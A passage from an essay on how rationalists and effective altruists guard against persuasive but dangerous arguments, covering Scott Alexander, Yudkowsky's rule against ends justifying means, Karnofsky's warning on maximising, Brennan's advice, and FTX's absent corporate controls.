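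### Rules against clever arguments

Rationalists have long known that clever arguments can be dangerous. In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions between planets. Alexander was convinced by Velikovsky, then by his critics, then by the replies to those critics. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. If a false argument would sound as persuasive as a true one, an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true, and it is reasonable to go back to what you believed before.

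This rule protects well against cranks, and it would have helped at Leverage. But it has the same drawback as cluster thinking, since a layperson who followed it in 2008 would have ignored Yudkowsky along with Velikovsky. Alexander knows that somebody has to take strange ideas seriously, but the rule provides no way to decide who. It's also least likely to help people who are sure they can tell sound strange ideas from crank ones.

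Yudkowsky's own safeguard applies to actions. In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", also from 2008, he argues that evolution gave us brains that are good at finding noble reasons for seizing power. He says that people who feel certain they must hurt someone for the greater good should therefore suspect their own brains before they trust the conclusion.

Suppose hurting an innocent person is for the best in one situation out of 1,000. You always recognise that situation, but you also wrongly convince yourself in 2% of the other 999, or about 20 times. You will then be wrong in about 20 of the 21 cases where you are convinced. A flat rule against hurting innocent people does better than your judgement, even though your judgement is right 98% of the time.

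But people can exempt themselves from a rule that rests on a calculation if they believe they make fewer mistakes than others. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried had considered the usual defences of such rules and thought they failed. Yudkowsky came close to making an exception himself when he argued that the leading AI developer would need a "pivotal act" to stop the others.

In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky warned that people who try to maximise one thing will give up everything else for it, so being slightly wrong about what matters can lead them to do something terrible. He thought most effective altruists avoided this because they were more moderate in practice than their theory demanded. He was probably right, but this means the movement's safety depends on its members not fully following its central idea.

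Brennan recommends being more skeptical of an argument the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. By that standard, the case for AI catastrophe warrants suspicion, because it is long and is often used to argue that little else matters. Good enough evidence for each step could still justify accepting it. Brennan's other suggestions are easier to follow. They are to keep some friends who aren't rationalists, to avoid getting a job, a home and therapy from the same people, and to choose projects that can visibly fail.

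All these rules rely on people restraining themselves or on friends noticing in time. FTX also lacked ordinary corporate safeguards, such as an independent board and competent accountants, which would have protected its customers better than an essay on ethics. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier overseen Enron's liquidation, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.
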